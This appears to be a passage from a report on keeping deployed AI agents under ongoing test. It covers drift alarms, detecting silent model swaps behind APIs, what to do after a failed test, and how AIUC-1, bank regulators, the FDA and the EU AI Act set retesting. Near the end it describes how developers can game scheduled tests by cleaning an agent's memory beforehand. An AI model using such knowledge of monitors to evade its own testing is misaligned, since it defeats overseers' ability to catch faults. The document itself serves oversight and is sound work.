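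The logarithm of the stake changes exactly as the CUSUM score does, rising by 0.693 after a failure and falling by 0.054 after a success, but it has no floor. Without the floor, the limit on false alarms holds for any length of time. But 1,000 normal tasks push the logarithm down to about −17, and if a fault then doubles the failure rate, it takes about 800 tasks just to return to zero. The betting test therefore suits questions with a clear start, such as whether the assistant has been failing too often since Monday's update, while CUSUM is better for a fault that could come at any time.

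A badly chosen bet makes certification slower but doesn't add false results. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an agent needed about 15 tasks on average to earn its certificate with one bet and 404 with another, while the rate of false certificates stayed within its limit. The certificate is permanent, so a certified agent still needs monitoring. The software kept one agent certified through 340 consecutive failures, as its design requires.

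An alarm may go off because the grader has changed. Li runs a second alarm on the anchors, the old answers that people have already scored. If this second alarm goes off before the main one, or within a set number of answers after it, the software attributes the main alarm to the grader. With a limit of 300 answers, it correctly attributed the alarm to a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. If the grader hasn't changed, the developers can run their fixed probes to find out whether the agent has got worse or its work has got harder.

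### Detecting a model that changes without notice

A provider can change the model behind an API without telling anyone, and running 200 probes every hour to find out would be expensive. Cheaper checks test whether the model's output has changed, without measuring its quality.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model served through an API. The method sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods, then shuffles the replies between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces such a large difference. It can detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146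 and $332 for two alternatives.

The researchers checked 189 endpoints (a particular model from a particular provider) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about suspected changes; two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, or a λ of about 0.017 a week. This is probably the closest thing to a measured decay rate for agents' test results, but it covers only the model and its serving software, and it counts changes whether or not they did harm.

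Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the text of the reply. With the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, set to zero, most prompts get the same first token every time. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the reply varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie.

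1. The tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps five that get more than one reply.
2. The tester records 50 replies to each of the five, as a reference.
3. At each later check, the tester sends each prompt three more times. If the replies no longer vary, the model has probably changed.

If two tokens are evenly tied, a prompt will get three identical replies by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts will do so about once in 1,000 checks.

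Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The eight changes amount to 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, so any estimate of λ depends heavily on which endpoints are sampled. The method also needs prompts with tied replies, which the researchers found on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints.

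Customers who buy access through a reseller have a similar problem, because the reseller may substitute another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for this.

A positive result from any of these checks should trigger the probe set, since the model may have changed without getting worse. A negative result doesn't rule out a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault sent 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong servers, 15 random requests would have had only an 11 per cent chance of including a misrouted one, and a single odd reply wouldn't have stood out.

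### After a failed test

An alarm may be false, but a failed full test calls for action even before anyone knows the cause. Srivastava's default is to stop the agent if it has already done serious harm, or if the failed safeguard was the only barrier against such harm. In less serious cases, the developers can restrict it. If the failure could have serious consequences, the restriction has to block the faulty path. Limiting the assistant to 5 per cent of clients would reduce the number of wrong invoices but not prevent them. A mail server that holds every invoice until the manager releases it would block them, provided that the manager reads each one.

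The developers then need to find the last date the assistant worked properly. CUSUM gives a first estimate, because the fault most likely began just after its score was last at zero. The developers can confirm this estimate by testing saved versions and memory snapshots. If the assistant passed eight weeks ago and fails now, they test the version from the middle of that period, then keep halving the period that contains the change. Three tests are enough to find the week it occurred. This method works if the fault appeared once and persisted, and if each test is large enough to distinguish a working version from a faulty one. If the decline was gradual, the developers should go back to the last test that was clearly above the minimum.

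All the work since that date is now in doubt, which could mean 2,000 tasks after eight weeks. Hsu and colleagues grade agents' actions by how hard they are to undo, which gives a sensible order for the review. Drafts are fully reversible, messages to outsiders are hard to take back, and payments are irreversible. The manager should therefore check every invoice and client email, then a random sample of internal work. The review should also cover the notes the assistant wrote during the fault, because they will otherwise remain after the repair.

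Any claim that a repair fixed the agent needs new evidence. For serious failures, Srivastava wants someone other than the repair team to verify the repair. Every failure should also lead to at least one change in the tests. If the assistant sent June's invoices to an old address and the probe set didn't catch the error, that request should become a permanent part of the set.

Once the repaired assistant passes, the developers reset the CUSUM score to zero and estimate the normal failure rate again. Xie points out that old calibration guarantees may also need rebuilding after such a break, so the assistant should consult the manager more often until new outcomes support a confidence threshold. The revalidation interval goes back to one week for every task the fault or the repair could have affected, while tests of unaffected parts keep their original expiry dates.

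## What standards and regulators require

A developer can calculate a revalidation interval from an agent's measured drift, but customers and regulators may have their own rules. As of the end of 2026, few of these rules set a date for the next test. Those that set one use round numbers, such as three or twelve months, which appear to be based on convention rather than measured drift.

### Quarterly tests under AIUC-1

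AIUC-1 is a voluntary private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Firms usually seek the certificate to reassure customers. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes these tests as red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent fail.

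LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* summarises the 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Five require outside tests at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, other risks the customer has defined, hallucinations and tool calls. The developer must also monitor outputs continuously and test internally before deploying any change that needs formal review or approval.

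An agent's growing memory would not trigger such a test, because nobody formally approves each note the agent writes. None of the 49 summaries mentions memory, although some of the controls cover its effects. One control requires safeguards against exposing a customer's data to other customers. Another covers factually incorrect outputs, which could include an outdated invoice address. But testers who start with an empty agent memory would find neither problem.

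Three months between tests is too long for the office assistant. At its earlier rate of decline, it would fall to 85.5 per cent by the next quarterly test, below its floor of 88. The model behind it could also change without notice. At the rates found in the two studies of commercial APIs, the chance of at least one change in a quarter is between 19 and 45 per cent, though many changes do no harm.

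AIUC runs the technical tests itself, while firms such as Schellman and BSI audit the developer's policies and controls. AIUC also helps developers fix any gaps before the tests, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose income came from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unreliable agents. That gives them a reason to be careful, but only about the kinds of failure their policies cover.

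The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides what to certify. Zeltser advises customers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask what was in the agent's memory during the tests.

### Banks: from a yearly review to judgement

US bank regulators have moved away from fixed review periods. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, they told banks to review each model at least once a year. Three agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), how often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical limits such as missing data. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, then monitor whether it still performs as expected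 when products, clients or markets change.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as an agent that rewrites its own notes every day, because these technologies are new and changing rapidly.

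The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the three agencies. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice of the new guidance, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In November the agency went further with OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. (The title is the US government's new term for AI.)

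The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure and not to technical sophistication. As an example, the OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the parts that bear on retesting:

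- A bank may reassess each use of AI before deployment and after any material change.
- The frequency of validation and monitoring may depend on the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, how much its outputs vary, and whether it relies on a model that a supplier keeps updating.
- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
- Data governance may cover data that the system creates in use, such as outputs and logs.

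An agent's notes to itself are data of this last kind, so an examiner could reasonably ask how a bank checks them. The OCC also mentions the rate of change, which comes close to a schedule based on drift. But the repeated "may" is deliberate, because the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Morrison Foerster mentions no formula for converting a rate of change into a revalidation date, so each bank would have to choose its own.

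### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators handle changing software by agreeing on changes in advance. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled medical devices. In these plans, manufacturers describe the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may need new authorisation. The guidance sets no common retest interval, because the tests depend on the changes in each plan.

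The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems. These include hiring systems, so the job-interview agent Zara would probably qualify if a firm used it in the EU. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It must also repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial.

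The only fixed period in the Act is for certificates issued by outside bodies, which last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. Many high-risk systems need only the provider's own assessment, which has no expiry date. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

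It is unclear whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory "continues to learn" in the Act's sense. Its behaviour changes with experience, which is a reason to think it does. If a system continues to learn, the Act also requires its provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later operation. An agent that infers new rules from its own mistaken bookings poses much the same risk.

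Planning changes in advance would work well for memory. The office assistant's developers could state that its memory may grow to 5,000 notes, that they will run the probe set after every 1,000 new notes, and that they will restore an earlier snapshot if the success rate falls below 88 per cent. Growth within these limits would be a planned change, so only growth beyond them would require a new assessment. The developers could base the limits on the drift they measure, which they couldn't do if revalidation were simply due after a fixed number of months.

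### Reassessment by frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable models have their own rules for reassessing them. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment when a model's effective training compute had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The two companies chose different thresholds for much the same problem, so the thresholds probably reflect judgement more than measurement.

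In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to publishing reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It did so voluntarily, but California law now requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish and review them at least once a year.

These rules concern whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by assisting with a biological weapon. A company could comply fully even if an office assistant built on its model sent every invoice to an old address. The assistant's developers would learn something useful from a new risk report, but it can't replace testing their own agent and its memory.

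AI 800-4, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. This is closer to the office assistant's problem, but the report surveys open challenges and imposes no duties or schedule.

### VITAL: setting the amount of testing by risk

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) developed *VITAL*, a proposed framework for validating agents in drug development, after reviewing 113 sources and interviewing 18 experts. They found that existing standards cover intended use, data governance and change control fairly well, but provide less guidance on limiting an agent's autonomy or reconstructing the steps it took.

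The framework gives each agent a risk score:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

A is the agent's autonomy, scored from 1 (retrieves information) to 10 (changes its behaviour over time). The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the multiplier for effects on patients ranges from 1 to 3. A risk score below 5 is low, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and anything above that critical. Effects on patients can also set a minimum category. For example, if an agent could influence who is eligible for a trial, its risk is at least high whatever its score.

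The category determines how thoroughly to test the agent, how closely to monitor it and what should trigger revalidation. Burugupalli and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans and runs analyses of disease patterns. It scores 8 for autonomy. Its results are easy to reverse and trace, so those two multipliers are 1, and it could affect patients indirectly, so the third is 1.25. The final score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is just enough for the high category. An assessor who saw no plausible effect on patients would score it 8, which is moderate. The researchers describe the multipliers as illustrative and want further work to test whether different assessors reach the same result.

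For the office assistant, the score depends on how the assessor treats its memory. Burugupalli and colleagues allow other industries to replace the patient multiplier with one for business consequences. Suppose the assistant carries out approved actions (autonomy 7), its emails are difficult to undo (1.5), its reasoning is partly explainable (1.25) and its errors affect the business indirectly (1.25). Multiplying these values gives a score of 16.4, which is high. If the assessor decides that an agent with a growing memory changes its behaviour over time, its autonomy rises to 10 and its score to 23.4, which is very high. The scale describes a level 10 agent as one that "learns & updates decision logic", so the assessor could defend either choice.

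A risk score helps developers decide how much evidence an agent needs, but it isn't enough to set a retest date. In the earlier cost formula, the best interval depends on both the cost of uncertainty and the speed of drift, and VITAL's score mostly reflects the cost of uncertainty. Two assistants could have the same score even if one stores 250 notes a week and the other stores ten. A developer would need to combine the score with a measured drift rate, for example by using the risk category to set the floor and the accepted risk of falling below it.

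### The rules side by side

The table leaves out NIST's report and the frontier developers' policies, because they don't set rules for testing a deployed agent.

| Rule and its force | Fixed period | Change that triggers reassessment | Monitoring | Who tests | Treatment of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (voluntary) | Tests every 3 months, certificate for 12 | Any change that needs formal approval | Continuous | AIUC and the developer | Absent from the summarised controls |
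| US bank guidance, April 2026 (not enforceable) | None | Depends on the model | Ongoing, at a frequency that suits the model | The bank or outside experts | Excludes agents altogether |
| OCC framework, November 2026 (not enforceable) | None; frequency may follow risk and rate of change | Material change | Adjusted to each use | Depends on the use | Data governance may cover data created in use |
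| FDA change plans, 2024 (guidance; authorised plans have legal effect) | None | Change outside the plan | Depends on the plan | The manufacturer | A plan can include automatic changes |
| EU AI Act, 2024 (law for high-risk systems) | 4 or 5 years at most for outside certificates | Substantial modification | Throughout the system's lifetime | The provider, sometimes an outside body | Allows learning within limits set in advance |
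| VITAL, 2026 (research proposal) | None; depends on risk | Set in the validation plan | Adjusted to risk | The developer, with expert reviewers | Top autonomy level covers agents that learn |

Most of these rules apply when somebody decides to change something. Memory grows without any such decision, so a developer could comply for a year without testing the agent with the memory it actually uses. The simplest remedy would be to treat a set amount of new memory as a change, like a new model or tool. Proposed invalidation lists for agents could easily include this.

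### Should everyone test at the same interval?

A uniform revalidation period lets customers compare suppliers without studying each one's statistics, and an auditor can check compliance by looking at two dates. A small firm that has never measured drift still knows when to test. As with any calendar rule, the scheduled tests also catch changes that nobody recorded.

It is also harder to manipulate than an interval that developers calculate for themselves, because they could choose probes that never get harder or exclude an awkward result as an outlier. Even an honest analysis involves many choices. In Zara's case, excluding one unexplained jump changed the estimated lifetime of the evidence from five weeks to indefinite, and a firm that wanted to avoid testing could easily justify the second figure.

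The main objection to a uniform period is that agents drift at very different speeds and do different amounts of harm. Laboratory guidance generally advises against fixed calibration intervals for similar reasons. In the earlier cost example, testing every 13 weeks puts the total cost of testing and drift 78 per cent above the minimum for the busy agent, whose ideal interval is 4 weeks, but only 23 per cent above it for the office assistant, whose ideal is 25 weeks. Unnecessary tests are a modest expense for an agent that changes slowly. A uniform period does more damage when it is too long, especially if people treat a valid certificate as proof that the agent still works.

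Developers can also game uniform revalidation periods. A developer who knows the test date can clean the agent's memory the week before or submit a fresh copy of the agent. Unannounced tests on a snapshot of the live memory would prevent this, but a supplier may not want to give that much access.

A good compromise would be to use the uniform period as an upper limit. Every agent would have a full test at least once a quarter, and sooner if its measured drift or a change to its parts made one necessary. Developers could use their own data to shorten the interval but not to extend it. Those with very stable agents would pay for some unnecessary tests. To reduce that cost, a certifying body could allow longer intervals for developers who submit their raw test results, so that someone else can check how they calculated the interval.
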